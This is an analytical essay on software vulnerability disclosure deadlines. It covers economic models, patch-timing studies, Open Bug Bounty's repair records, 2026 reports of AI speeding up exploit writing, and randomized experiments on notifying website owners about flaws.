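Some economists have defended publication without a grace period. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby modelled disclosure as a game between rational agents who each want to minimise their own losses. They found that full public disclosure can be an equilibrium, meaning no one would gain by changing course alone, and they give conditions under which it is good for society. So a finder who publishes at once need not be the vandal or self-promoter that vendors sometimes suggest. The result doesn't show that finders usually act to minimise their own losses, or that the conditions usually hold.

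Models of this kind can show that a deadline might help or hurt. They can't tell anyone how strongly real owners react.

### Patch releases before and after disclosure

The best-known estimate comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Two of the four had worked on the 2008 model. They tested whether vendors released patches faster once a flaw was public, using data on flaws and patches from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list and kept a database of flaws.

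They measured speed by the hazard rate, the chance that a vendor which hasn't yet released a patch will release one at a given moment. This suits the problem better than an average repair time because some vendors still haven't released a patch by the end of any such study, and leaving them out would make vendors look faster than they are. The hazard rate can also account for a flaw that is secret at first and public later.

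Disclosure raised this rate to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. If vendors had a constant 1% chance each day of releasing a patch, half would release one within 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would do so within 28 days. Real vendors are less regular, since a patch takes time to write and few appear in the first days, but the effect is clearly large.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower to respond to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The main findings held in a second public data set.

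Vendors' slower response to flaws from other channels may mean that they take CERT/CC more seriously than an unknown finder. If so, a volunteer platform like Open Bug Bounty would put less pressure on them with the same deadline. But CERT/CC chooses its cases, and it may take on flaws that vendors would have patched quickly anyway, for reasons that a severity score doesn't capture.

The same difficulty affects the main result, because nobody assigned flaws at random to be published or kept secret. A finder may publish because a vendor seems slow, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. Or a finder may publish, perhaps by agreement, when the vendor is about to release a patch anyway, which would make disclosure look more effective. Controlling for the severity of the flaw and the type of vendor removes some of the differences between published and secret flaws, but not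 those missing from the data, such as how hard the patch was to write or what the vendor and finder said in private.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated how vendors behave after a flaw has become public, but the case for a grace period rests mostly on what vendors do beforehand, while they can still avoid publication. CERT/CC had used a 45-day deadline since 2000, so comparing its later cases with one another can't show what the same vendors would have done without a deadline. An intermediary could find out by randomly assigning vendors different deadlines, but it would have to leave some users exposed for longer.

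The vendors in the data were software makers, with products, customers and usually someone who could write a patch. A small shop whose website was built years ago by a freelancer has much less reason to respond, and may have no means of doing so. The study gives good evidence that publication puts pressure on attentive vendors, but much less evidence about inattentive owners, whose users would lose the most from publication.

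### Shorter secrets in 2026

The grace period is meant to keep users safe while the owner fixes the flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports an argument by Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, that it no longer does. He thinks the 90-day window assumes that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, that anyone else will take time to spot it, that the vendor has a comfortable head start on the patch, and that attackers need days or weeks to build an exploit (a working attack) from a published patch.

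His first case is an online shop where anyone could complete a purchase without paying. When he reported the flaw in April 2026, the owner told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Since so many people reported it, others may have found it and told nobody. In Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*, Dorsky, who sorts incoming reports, says he now sees a "wave of duplicate reports within days" and worries that criminals could repeat the findings as easily as honest finders can.

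This is one sorter's impression from one shop, and many people look for flaws that give away free goods. It is still relevant to the illustration's figure of 10 a day. If users instead lose 50 a day before publication, because many more attackers already know about the flaw, publication makes less difference. An owner that bears a tenth of the losses then repairs on day 134 without a deadline, because the damage is already hurting it, and the deadline cuts users' losses from about 6,700 to 5,000. If the owner bears a thousandth, a deadline still raises users' losses, but by about a third instead of nearly tripling them. The share an owner must bear for the deadline to help drops from 6.4% to about 3.8%. The case for keeping a flaw secret on behalf of an unresponsive owner is therefore weaker when more attackers already know about it, as Project Zero has long argued.

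Anand's second case concerns React, a widely used framework for building websites. After its maintainers released several security patches, he compared the old and new source code and used a language model to help him write a working exploit. This took 30 minutes, while experienced engineers used to need days, according to The Decoder. Such speed affects the period after a repair more than the deadline. Project Zero's 30 days of secrecy after a timely patch achieve little if the patch is open-source code, because anyone can work out the details from it on the first day. The teapot shop is less exposed because its code stays on its own server, so outsiders can't compare the old and new versions.

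In 2026, attackers quickly exploited two newly published flaws in Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most servers. In late April, the team Xint Code published "Copy Fail", a flaw it had found with an hour of AI scanning. A 732-byte script gave an attacker full control of nearly any Linux system dating back to 2017, and within days Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors on a flaw called "Dirty Frag" so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

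Copy Fail had probably drawn attention to that part of Linux, which would make Dirty Frag an unusually bad test of an embargo. But five days is a very short time to keep a secret compared with the 45, 90 and 120 days that intermediaries promise, and the people keeping this one had strong reasons to do so.

Few attacks, however, have been confirmed on flaws found with AI help. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck identified 1,061 published flaws that were found with AI help and confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, produced more than 23,000 findings, which led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack.

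Among flaws that attackers did use, however, the attacks came sooner. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days a year earlier to 80. Attackers struck about 200 flaws within a month. About 23% of the attacked flaws had their first confirmed attack on or before the day of disclosure, so the secrecy had failed to protect at least some users in those cases. (Some of these flaws became public only because somebody noticed the attack, which makes the 23% a poor measure of how often attackers get to a flaw that a finder has quietly reported.)

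Joos's 80-day median must refer only to flaws that were attacked. Joos writes that half of "all flaws" are attacked within 80 days, which can't be right if attackers use only about one flaw in a hundred. VulnCheck can also count only detected attacks.

Together the two sets of figures suggest that the illustration's 100 a day is an average over very unequal cases. Most published flaws attract no known attack, but a few attract a great many within days. A teapot shop's owner who knew this might reasonably ignore the deadline, and would usually come to no harm. An intermediary can't easily tell in advance which flaws will be attacked, though a third of the attacked ones were in content management systems, the programs that many small websites run on.

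Anand wants finders to press for shorter deadlines and vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies as soon as they are reported. Tom's Hardware reports his view that the 90-day window now protects nobody. The illustration only partly supports shortening deadlines in general. When users lose 50 a day before publication, a 45-day deadline still leaves the middle owner's users worse off than a 90-day one, because the owner doesn't work any faster. Cheaper repair would justify the shorter deadline. If AI tools cut the cost of a repair to a quarter, and users again lose 10 a day before publication, that owner would finish on day 47 under a 45-day deadline and on day 90 under a 90-day one. Its users would lose about 690 with the shorter deadline instead of 900.

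So it matters whether owners gain as much from AI as finders and attackers do. Anand urges development teams to have language models check patches and scan the code they depend on, but he thinks attackers are currently ahead. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, takes the other side for Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and relies on embargoes. She argues that the speed of AI can't replace a process that depends on people and trust. She has a point about repairs, because someone has to test them and other firms have to adopt them, whatever the deadline. But trust among the people who know a secret helps less when outsiders can find the same flaw themselves.

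### Listing a site and withholding the details

Open Bug Bounty's practice of listing a site while hiding the details assumes that the details are what an attacker needs.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer who tested whether his AI agents could find a flaw in his own project when he knew only roughly what it was about. They found it, and he could have exploited it well before the public patch. The maintainer concludes that open-source projects will have to change how they handle security reports. Simon Willison, a software developer whom Schneier also quotes, thinks such quick discovery is incompatible with existing embargo practices.

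The maintainer knew his own code, which would have made the search easier for him than for a stranger. He also had a hint about the nature of the flaw, which Project Zero's early listings don't give. His experience is a reason for Project Zero to keep leaving out the type of flaw, and perhaps to be careful with small products, where the product's name alone narrows the search.

An Open Bug Bounty entry already contains the kind of hint he had, and a simple script could follow it up on a site as small as the teapot shop's. AI agents add the ability to work through a long list of sites with little supervision, including sites whose forms are too unusual for a simple script.

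In the illustration, a listing that helps attackers raises users' losses before the deadline. Where the owner bears a tenth of the losses, the 90-day deadline saved users about 1,610. If the listing alone raised users' losses from 10 a day to about 28, that saving would disappear, even if nobody published any details until day 90. If the listing were as useful to attackers as full details, users would lose about 9,500, more than three times as much as with no deadline.

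A listing has benefits that this calculation leaves out. It warns customers, who can buy their teapots elsewhere, and it may shame the shop into acting before the deadline. But people rarely check a list of vulnerable websites before buying from a small shop, and an attacker searching for easy targets has a much better reason to read the list.

An intermediary could keep most of the pressure on a site's owner by privately telling them that it will list the site in 90 days, and withholding the site's name and the type of flaw until then. Finders would have to wait for public credit. Owners who never read the notice would still gain nothing, but their customers would be no easier to attack during those 90 days than before.

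## What became of 158,794 reports on Open Bug Bounty

Open Bug Bounty records the date of each step in a report and keeps the page online, so outsiders can see how website owners behaved before and after day 90. In October 2017 Ruohonen and Allodi collected 158,794 of these reports, submitted since 2015. The US National Vulnerability Database held about half as many flaws at the time. All but 38 of the reports concerned XSS flaws, which are usually trivial to correct, so few owners can have delayed because the fix was difficult.

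### A few finders and many obscure sites

Only 703 finders submitted all these reports. They averaged 226 each, but the median was ten, and about 19% reported a single flaw. The most prolific finder sent over 23,000 in less than three years, about one in seven of the total and an average of at least 21 a day.

The repair figures therefore mostly cover websites that a few people's scanners happened to reach. The most active quarter of finders submitted almost all the reports on sites too obscure to appear in Alexa's ranking of websites by traffic. Some of the other sites were much more important. In 464 cases the domain name contained "bank", and two domains belonged to Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

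This concentration may have slowed repairs. If just one in ten owners had written to the most prolific finder for details, that person would have had to answer two messages a day for years.

### Fast evaluation and slow repair

Ruohonen and Allodi measured the time to evaluate, from the finder's submission to the platform's notice to the owner, and the time to patch, from that notice to the repair. Suppose a finder reports the teapot shop on 1 March, the platform sends its notice on 2 March and the shop repairs its search page on 1 October. The time to evaluate is one day and the time to patch is 213 days.

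Evaluation was very fast, as expected for a largely automatic test. Repair was slow, with both the mean and the median time to patch over seven months. Sites repaired about 14% of the flaws in less than three months, and the slowest repair took a little over two years. At least 19% of the reports had no repair date, so Ruohonen and Allodi infer that those sites were probably still vulnerable.

They had expected owners to repair XSS flaws quickly. In the owners' defence, they add that the repair times resemble those in reward programmes for conventional software such as web browsers. But browser flaws are usually harder to repair, so similar times suggest that website owners were comparatively slow.

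Owners who pay for reports seem to have repaired flaws faster. eWeek published HackerOne's average repair times from January 2016 to May 2017, which ranged from 31 days in retail and e-commerce to 90 days in government. But HackerOne's customers had asked for reports and had presumably set aside staff to deal with them. The gap may be due more to which owners sign up than to anything HackerOne does.

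Popular sites were no faster than obscure ones. Ruohonen and Allodi calculated the correlation between a site's popularity rank and each measure, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. It was 0.002 for time to evaluate, across 94,145 reports, and −0.003 for time to patch, across 75,834. This is surprising, because a well-known site should have more staff and clearer contact details. But the patching figure covers only flaws that somebody repaired, so popular sites may still have been more likely to repair a flaw. A straight-line measure could also miss a difference confined to the few thousand largest sites.

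Ruohonen and Allodi also saw no sign of learning. Domains with several reports, about 26% of the total, had similar median times to domains with one, and owners responded no faster to prolific finders than to occasional ones. Both comparisons are weak tests. A site with many flaws may be badly maintained, which could hide whatever its owner learned from the first notice. A better test would compare the same owner's first and fifth repairs.

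### The flaws missing from the averages

An average time to patch can include only flaws with a repair date. Suppose five shops receive notices, and four repair their pages after 2, 5, 7 and 11 months, a median of six months. The fifth never repairs its page. Counting it raises the median to seven months, and the mean can no longer be calculated. Ruohonen and Allodi had to drop a little over 32,000 reports because of missing dates. If most of those flaws were still open, the typical report waited longer for a repair than their seven-month figure suggests.

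Repair times also appeared to improve from year to year. Ruohonen and Allodi suggest that owners responded faster as the platform became better known. However, the data ended in October 2017, so a report from early 2017 could enter the average only if the owner repaired the flaw within nine or ten months. Suppose that owners never changed, and that repairs were always spread evenly over the 24 months after notice. The repairs visible in October 2017 would average 10.5 months for notices sent 21 months earlier, and 4.5 months for notices sent nine months earlier. Repair times would appear to have more than halved even though owners were no faster.

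The platform's growing reputation may still have helped. Comparing the share of reports repaired by day 90 in each year, using only reports at least 90 days old, would test this. The hazard rate that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used for software patches would also work.

Ruohonen and Allodi describe the repairs after the first three months as scattered fairly evenly up to the maximum repair time, but this can't be quite right if the median is just over seven months. About 14% of the repairs came in the first three months, or under 5% a month. Another 36% must have come between then and the median, or 7% to 9% a month. Recorded repairs therefore sped up at about the time finders could first publish the details.

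Publication, or the threat of it, may have prompted some owners to make repairs, which would fit the faster patching that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found after disclosure. But the acceleration may come from how the platform recorded repairs. Vulners' *jimrichardson.com XSS vulnerability* (2017) is a copy of a report from 6 October 2017 that the platform last checked 90 days later, on 4 January. In Vulners' *ascopubs.org XSS vulnerability* (2017), the last check came after 91 days. If the platform often rechecked pages around the deadline, it may have dated a repair made on day 20 to day 90 or later, and some of the seven months would be the platform's delay in checking.

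Three records are too few to establish a schedule, and in the third, Vulners' *149.202.210.188 XSS vulnerability* (2017), the last check came after 58 days. In 2019, Open Bug Bounty announced that owners could now request a check "at any time" to change a report's status to fixed. Before then, an owner who had repaired a page may have had to wait for the platform's next check.

### How many reports reached day 90

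If 19% of reports had no repair, owners repaired the other 81%. If 14% of those repairs took less than three months, owners repaired about 11% of all reported flaws in that time. A 90-day deadline would have passed with the flaw still open in roughly 89% of reports, or some 140,000.

This estimate assumes the 14% is a share of the repaired flaws; if Ruohonen and Allodi meant a share of all reports, the result is 86%. The estimate also includes reports from the last weeks before October 2017, which hadn't yet reached day 90, but leaving them out would probably lower it by only about one percentage point.

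It also treats a missing date as a missing repair, which is more doubtful. The ascopubs.org report had the status "patch verification in progress", so the owner may have repaired the flaw before the platform recorded it. Open Bug Bounty's *testmy.net Cross Site Scripting Vulnerability* lists reports on a site whose owner runs a reward programme on the platform and so presumably reads its notices. The platform marked reports from 3 and 7 December 2018 as patched, but one from 6 December as unpatched. The owner may have missed that flaw, or nobody may have updated its status.

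Suppose, at the other extreme, that owners took no more than three months to repair each flaw without a date. Then about 70% of all reports would still have been open at day 90. The true share could be well below that only if many repairs were recorded late. The plausible range is wide, but even its lower end is evidence against the view that a deadline makes most website owners act before it expires.

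Ruohonen and Allodi don't report how many finders later published the details. By September 2018 the submission form on Open Bug Bounty had a field for automatic disclosure, so some finders may have arranged publication when they reported the flaw. If many did, the platform was regularly publishing working attacks on sites that were still vulnerable.

### Whether the notices arrived

A slow repair could mean that the owner ignored the notice or never received it. Ruohonen and Allodi doubted the platform's notice dates because they came so soon after the reports were submitted, even though reaching an owner is much harder than testing for XSS. They concluded that either the volunteers were exceptionally good at reaching owners or something was wrong with the dates.

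A later record shows where the date comes from. According to Vulners (2018), a finder submitted a report at 19:44 on 26 November 2018. The platform gave 19:53 as the time when it verified the flaw, notified the operator and published the page without technical details. For the notice, 19:53 can only be the time when the platform sent its messages. The record would look the same if every message had gone to an address that nobody read.

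The study's definition of the time to evaluate adds to the uncertainty. Some older reports had a separate evaluation date, which Ruohonen and Allodi used. For newer reports, they used the earlier of two notice dates, one for a standard message and one for a customised message. The time to evaluate therefore doesn't always end with a notice, and for newer reports it may end with the standard message, which is probably less likely to reach the right person.

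The time to patch measures an owner's response only if the notice arrived. Suppose the teapot shop never hears of its flaw, and after eight months replaces its old website with a new one that handles search text properly. The platform's test no longer makes an alert box appear, so the platform can record a repair at eight months. Accidental repairs like this would happen gradually over a long period, as many of the recorded repairs did, but so would repairs by owners who read the notice and gave it low priority.

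### The platform's later totals

Open Bug Bounty has grown roughly tenfold since 2017. Its front page gives totals of "coordinated disclosures" and fixed vulnerabilities. The totals below come from copies of its pages and announcements from several years.

| Date | Reports | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 266,899 | not given |
| During 2019 | not given | over 200,000 |
| 27 October 2022 | not given | 1,000,000 |
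| About 19 April 2024 | 1,702,924 | 1,382,515 |
| About 27 April 2024 | 1,704,865 | 1,383,494 |

At the last count, the platform had marked 81% of the flaws as fixed. That is almost the same share as in October 2017, although owners had nearly seven more years to fix the older ones. The share is respectable, and it doesn't contradict the estimate for day 90 because it counts every fix equally, whether the owner took two days or two years.

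The two copies from April 2024 are about eight days apart. In that time the platform added 1,941 reports and 979 repairs, or roughly 240 reports and 120 repairs a day. It had averaged about 700 reports a day since September 2018, and about 700 repairs a day between October 2022 and April 2024. Activity seems to have fallen sharply, though that week may have been unusual. These totals are now more than two years old. A finder was still submitting in August 2024, the date of Vulners' *securitymedia.org Cross Site Scripting vulnerability OBB-3953931* (2024).

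The number in that title is more than twice the platform's total of reports four months earlier. If the platform numbers its submissions in order, over half of them never entered the total, perhaps because volunteers rejected them or finders deleted them. The total includes private reports, but Open Bug Bounty leaves them out of its detailed statistics, so it's unclear whether the count of repairs includes them. It's also unclear how often anyone rechecks old entries. The April 2024 copy of one small Croatian site's page still listed two reports from February 2019 as "unpatched".

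The share of reports fixed in a running total also depends heavily on the age of the reports. Anthropic (2026), an AI developer, keeps a similar public count of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. As of 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Many of Anthropic's reports are recent, while some of Open Bug Bounty's had been waiting for nine years, so the nearly sevenfold difference in fix rates doesn't show that website owners are that much more responsive than open-source maintainers.

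*Open Bug Bounty has fixed 1 million vulnerabilities* (Hainzinger, 2022) credits the platform with the 2022 milestone. The platform repairs nothing itself, so the claim must be that its notices led owners to make the repairs. The totals can't establish this, because some flaws could have disappeared anyway through new software, redesigns and closed businesses. Testing the claim would require a comparison group of sites with the same kind of flaw whose owners received no notice. If 75% of those flaws had disappeared over the same period, the notices would account for only six percentage points of the 81%, but if 20% had disappeared, the notices would account for most of it.

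Some owners certainly acted on a report. In April 2024, PubPharm wrote on the platform that a finder had discovered an XSS flaw on its website, supplied the information it needed and checked the repair. Mars thanked another finder for reporting a flaw, which it had quickly fixed. Between the two April copies, one new recommendation appeared on the front page, compared with 979 new repairs. Most owners who act on a notice probably never write a recommendation, so counting recommendations gives only a very low minimum for the number who acted.

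## Field experiments on notifying website owners

Several research teams have created a comparison group that Open Bug Bounty's records lack, made up of equally vulnerable sites whose owners were not notified. They scan the web for a flaw, then randomly assign each site's owner to receive one of several versions of a notice, or no notice until the experiment ends. They rescan every site for several weeks and count the repairs. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be about equally popular and equally well maintained, so a difference in repairs too large to be due to chance must come from the notices.

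Notices look far more effective than they are when a study has no control group, meaning sites whose owners are not notified. For *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent notices in January 2016 about 35,092 vulnerable sites that ran WordPress, a program for building websites. A month later, 9,055 of those sites no longer had the flaw. But the flaw had also disappeared from 23.3% of the control group, often because the owners had updated WordPress for their own reasons. About 8,170 of the 9,055 repairs would therefore probably have happened anyway, which leaves roughly 880 caused by the notices, or one for every 40 sites.

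### Four experiments

The 2016 experiment divided 44,790 sites into five equal groups, one of which was a control. For the other four, Stock and colleagues wrote to standard addresses such as security@, to the address in WHOIS (the public register of who holds each domain name), to the company hosting the site, or to national computer emergency teams and similar bodies. They sent reminders after two and four weeks.

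Besides the WordPress sites, the experiment included 925 sites with XSS flaws among the 10,000 most visited. Owners couldn't remove these flaws by updating a program, and had probably never heard of them. After a month, the flaw was gone from four of the 185 control sites and 93 of the 740 notified ones, so here the notices caused about one repair for every ten notified sites.

The XSS group is the better comparison for Open Bug Bounty. If unnotified sites kept losing their flaws at 2.2% a month, about 40% would have lost them after two years. The platform's notices would then account for about half of its 81%. But the monthly rate is based on only four sites, all popular, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

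At about the same time, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016) notified thousands of network operators about other kinds of flaw, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Their notices also raised the repair rate, but not by much overall.

In February 2017, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested six versions of an email on 24,536 sites for their paper *Didn't You Hear Me?* Some sites ran old versions of WordPress. Others exposed a folder belonging to Git, a program that tracks changes to source code. A stranger could use the folder to rebuild the site's code and perhaps find passwords in it.

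Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, studied a breach of data protection law rather than a security flaw. They looked for German sites that used Google Analytics, a service that records visits, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. In July 2019 they notified the owners by letter or email. The notices came from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group, and warned of harm to visitors' privacy, of a breach of the law, or of a breach and the possible fine. The study tested all 18 combinations and included a control group.

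| Experiment and flaw | Sites | Length | Repaired, notified groups | Repaired, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, 2016: old WordPress | 43,865 | 33 days | 25.1–26.5% | 23.3% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016: XSS | 925 | 33 days | 8.6–16.8% | 2.2% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2017: exposed Git folder | 9,721 | Six weeks | 20.4–25.8% | 13.0% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2017: old WordPress | 14,815 | Six weeks | 15.8–17.7% | 14.2% |
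| Maass and colleagues, 2019: data protection setting | 4,754 | Two months | 33.9–76.3% | 9.2% |

Notices had the least effect on WordPress sites, where attentive owners had already updated and most of the others were neglecting theirs. They had the most effect in Germany, where owners were legally liable, the fix was simple, and a free online tool let them check whether it had worked. Even there, 43% of the notified owners had not acted after two months.

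Owners who responded usually did so fast. Maass and colleagues found that most repairs came within seven to ten days. In the 2016 experiment, WordPress owners who opened the report either repaired the flaw within about five days or repaired it at the same pace as the control group, although XSS flaws took longer because somebody had to write the fix. Open Bug Bounty's median repair time is over seven months, and a repair that late is more likely to result from publication, a reminder from someone else or a redesign than from the first notice.

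The four teams measured the effect of notices that gave no deadline. None compared them with notices saying the flaw would become public on a certain date.

### Where the notices were lost

For a notice to get the teapot shop's search page repaired, the sender must be able to find an address for the shop, and the message must arrive. Someone must then open it, believe it, and either act on it or pass it to someone who does.

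In the 2016 experiment, most notices failed before anyone opened the online report. When Stock and colleagues wrote to the four standard addresses, every message bounced for half of the WordPress sites. In the group contacted through the WHOIS register, 19% of the sites had no email address listed. For 55% of the WordPress sites in these two groups, the researchers heard nothing either way, which could mean a spam filter, an unread mailbox or an owner who wasn't interested. Across all channels, somebody opened the report for only 2,064 of the 35,832 notified sites (5.8%). About 40% of the sites whose report was opened then repaired the flaw.

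To find out whether people who didn't reply had opened the 2017 email, Stock and colleagues put a logo in one version of it. The recipient's mail program had to fetch the logo from the researchers' server, so they could tell that somebody had opened the message.

| Step | Exposed Git folder | Old WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites notified | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Somebody opened the email | 490 | 642 |
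| Then opened the full report | 129 | 96 |
| Then repaired the flaw | 96 | 32 |

For both flaws, nobody is known to have opened about 70% of the notices. Most of those who did open the email ignored the report. Three-quarters of the Git owners who read the report repaired the flaw, but most of the WordPress owners who read it did nothing. The researchers later asked 360 site operators who had opened the WordPress report why the flaw was still there. Of the 15 who replied, six thought a repair unnecessary. Others had forgotten, weren't responsible for the site's content or feared that an update would break their plugins.

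Counting openings by the logo misses some, because some mail programs don't fetch images. Among Git sites with no recorded opening, 18% repaired the flaw, compared with 13% of the control group, so some of their owners had probably read the email. They could have acted on the email alone, because it named the problem.

Google's mail service seems to have stopped many of the messages. Recipients on Google's servers opened about 10% of the Git emails, compared with 45% at Microsoft and 37% at other providers. Google handled nearly a third of the first-round emails that didn't bounce, so its spam filter may have reduced the experiment's effect considerably.

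Maass and colleagues spent far more effort on the first two steps. German law requires almost every website to publish its owner's contact details, and three researchers independently copied them for each site. Fewer than 4% of the emails and 6% of the letters came back as undeliverable, although a spam filter can block an email without returning it. Most of the remaining failures came after delivery. Of the 54 owners who explained in a survey why they hadn't changed the setting, 22 said they hadn't known of the problem and 20 said they didn't know how to fix it. Only six said they had thought the notice wasn't serious, though people who distrust a message are also unlikely to answer the sender's survey.

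### Hosting companies and national teams

An intermediary that can't find a website's owner might ask the company that hosts the site, which bills the owner and so must have a working address. In the 2016 experiment, this helped less than one would expect. Hosting companies responsible for nearly half of the WordPress sites in their group acknowledged the notice, but the five largest, with 2,082 sites between them, opened none of the reports. Stock and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who put malware on test sites at 20 hosting companies and then reported the sites. The companies ignored 64% of the complaints.

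National teams replied more often but seem to have forwarded little. Of the 20 that Stock and colleagues wrote to, 18 responded, but 10 of those 18 never opened a report. The group that included these teams had the highest repair rate for XSS flaws, at 16.8%, but half of the reports opened in that group went through Ops-T, a closed community of security professionals. Without Ops-T, notifying national teams worked about as well as writing to the owners. The German team was more willing to pass notices on, probably because it already knew the university that sent them.

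For WordPress flaws, the WHOIS register was the best channel. Its advantage over the control group was 3.2 percentage points, or 13.8% in relative terms, a figure that USENIX, which published the paper, corrected from 15.4% in its *Errata Slip*. Hosting companies and national teams were less than a percentage point behind. Li and colleagues also did better by writing to the networks' own contacts than by going through national teams. In *Make notifications great again*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017) found it slightly more effective to write to the operators of misconfigured nameservers (the machines that translate domain names into addresses) than to the owners of the domains.

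Notifiers can reach the national teams. The slides for the Shadowserver Foundation's 2025 talk *Collaborative response to emerging critical RCE vulnerabilities in exposed edge devices* list 201 such teams in 135 countries that receive the non-profit's data on vulnerable systems. The harder step is from the team to the site owner, and a team has little power over an owner who ignores it.

Hosting companies and internet providers do have that power. During the 2016 experiment, some hosting companies threatened to take customers' sites offline unless the customers repaired the flaw quickly, and the researchers stepped in to stop them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, called the repair rates from large-scale notices "disappointing" and tested a harsher method, quarantining vulnerable systems until their owners repaired them. Maass and colleagues report that quarantine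 worked better than email. An intermediary that doesn't control the owner's connection can't quarantine a system, and publication is the only comparable pressure it has.

### Notices that look like fraud

People learn to delete unexpected emails about security problems that contain a link and come from an unfamiliar sender. Ten respondents to the 2017 survey had found the notice in their spam folder. One respondent wrote that bug bounty hunters had once "hounded me for payment" over another site, and another wrote that such emails usually turn out to be sales pitches. Dishonest finders have given owners good reason to be suspicious, which makes it harder for honest finders to be believed.

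Making the email look more official made little difference. Stock and colleagues signed one version with a certificate that proved who sent it. Among owners of exposed Git folders, that version did slightly worse than the plain one (22.5% against 25.8%). A version with the university's logo did no better. No version beat all the others by more than chance could explain.

One version of the notice resembled Open Bug Bounty's. It said in a friendly tone that the site had a security issue, gave no details, and asked for the address of the person responsible. This version had the lowest repair rate for the Git flaw, 20.4%. The group was small, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result does not support withholding details from the first notice.

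Recipients in the 2017 survey said they distrusted links and wanted the whole report in the email. Li and colleagues found that more detailed messages led to more repairs. Stock and colleagues had seen the opposite in 2016. When they finally notified the control group, with all the details in the email, WordPress owners repaired their sites less often than those who had received a link. But by then the control group contained only sites that had stayed vulnerable for a month, whose owners were presumably the least attentive. The long emails also contained several links, which may have triggered spam filters.

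The sender made a modest difference in Germany. Owners contacted by the law group fixed the problem 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the private citizen and 54% for the computer scientists. In the survey, owners trusted the private citizen least, and some wondered why a stranger would pay postage to tell them about their website. Yet owners acted on his message about as often as on the computer scientists'. Three earlier experiments had found little difference between senders. Maass and colleagues suggest that owners care more about whether a sender could cause them trouble than whether they recognise the sender, but they didn't collect data to test this.

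The argument in the message mattered more than who sent it. In the first five weeks, about 30% of owners acted on the privacy warning, 43% on the warning that they were breaking the law, and 50% on the legal warning that also mentioned fines. A fine raises the owner's share of the losses, and in the earlier illustration of deadlines, a larger share also led to earlier repairs. Publication should work the same way, but less reliably, because the harm from a published XSS flaw falls mostly on customers.

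Letters did better than emails in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), at 60.3% against 49.1%, but the postage cost Maass and colleagues about €5,000 for addresses in just one country. In the 2017 experiment, Stock and colleagues tried letters, phone calls, web forms, social media and hand-picked email addresses on 364 owners who hadn't reacted to the earlier emails. Phone calls worked best, with 8 of 46 owners opening the report, while none of the 91 new emails led to an opened report. The work took about 60 hours and ended with 19 repairs. That much time is worth spending on a bank's website, but volunteers don't have it for most of the reports on a platform like Open Bug Bounty.

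In the German survey, about a third of the owners who explained why they trusted the notice mentioned being able to verify the message or its sender. Nearly half of the notified owners used the researchers' free checking tool, and most of those who fixed the setting had used it. Keen owners may have been more likely both to use the tool and to fix the setting. When Çetin and colleagues randomly gave some operators a demonstration of the flaw in 2017, the demonstration made no significant difference to repairs.

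The evidence on reminders is just as divided. Li and colleagues found that a second message had no effect. In the 2017 experiment, the gap between the notified Git sites and the control group grew from 7 to 11 percentage points after the first reminder and stopped growing after the second. In Germany, the share of owners who had acted rose from 41.2% before the reminder to 56.6% a month later, and Maass and colleagues consider the reminder obviously effective. They are probably right, because few owners were still acting when it went out and few in the control group acted in those weeks. But every owner who hadn't acted got a reminder, so the experiment couldn't compare them with similar owners who got none. By mistake, some owners also received a more threatening letter than planned. Sending one reminder takes little effort, but Open Bug Bounty's rules don't promise one.

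### A standard place for a security contact

Many notices never reached website owners because senders had to guess the address. In the 2017 experiment, 85% of the first emails to security@ bounced. An outsider would try that address first, and Open Bug Bounty and the Zero Day Initiative both write to standard addresses like it. Guessing fails because owners often use an address on another domain, as was the case for 37% of the email addresses that German owners published. WHOIS worked better in 2016 and 2017, but since 2018 registrars have hidden many domain holders' details to comply with European data protection law.

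RFC 9116, an internet specification published in 2022, describes how website owners can say where to send security reports by putting a short text file called security.txt in a fixed place on the site. The file must contain an expiry date and at least one contact, such as an email address or a web form. It can also list the languages the staff read and link to the owner's disclosure policy and a key for encrypting reports. Programs can read the file, so an intermediary with 10,000 vulnerable sites to notify could collect the contacts in minutes. The file does not by itself give anyone permission to test the site.

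Adoption has been low. Scans in the year of publication found the file on few of the top million sites, and it was rarest on the less popular of these. This is expected, since an owner who knows about the standard and follows it probably also has a mailbox that somebody reads. A teapot shop whose site a freelancer built years ago will have neither the file nor such a mailbox. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) finds that the security community still lacks agreed best practices for notifying large numbers of affected parties.

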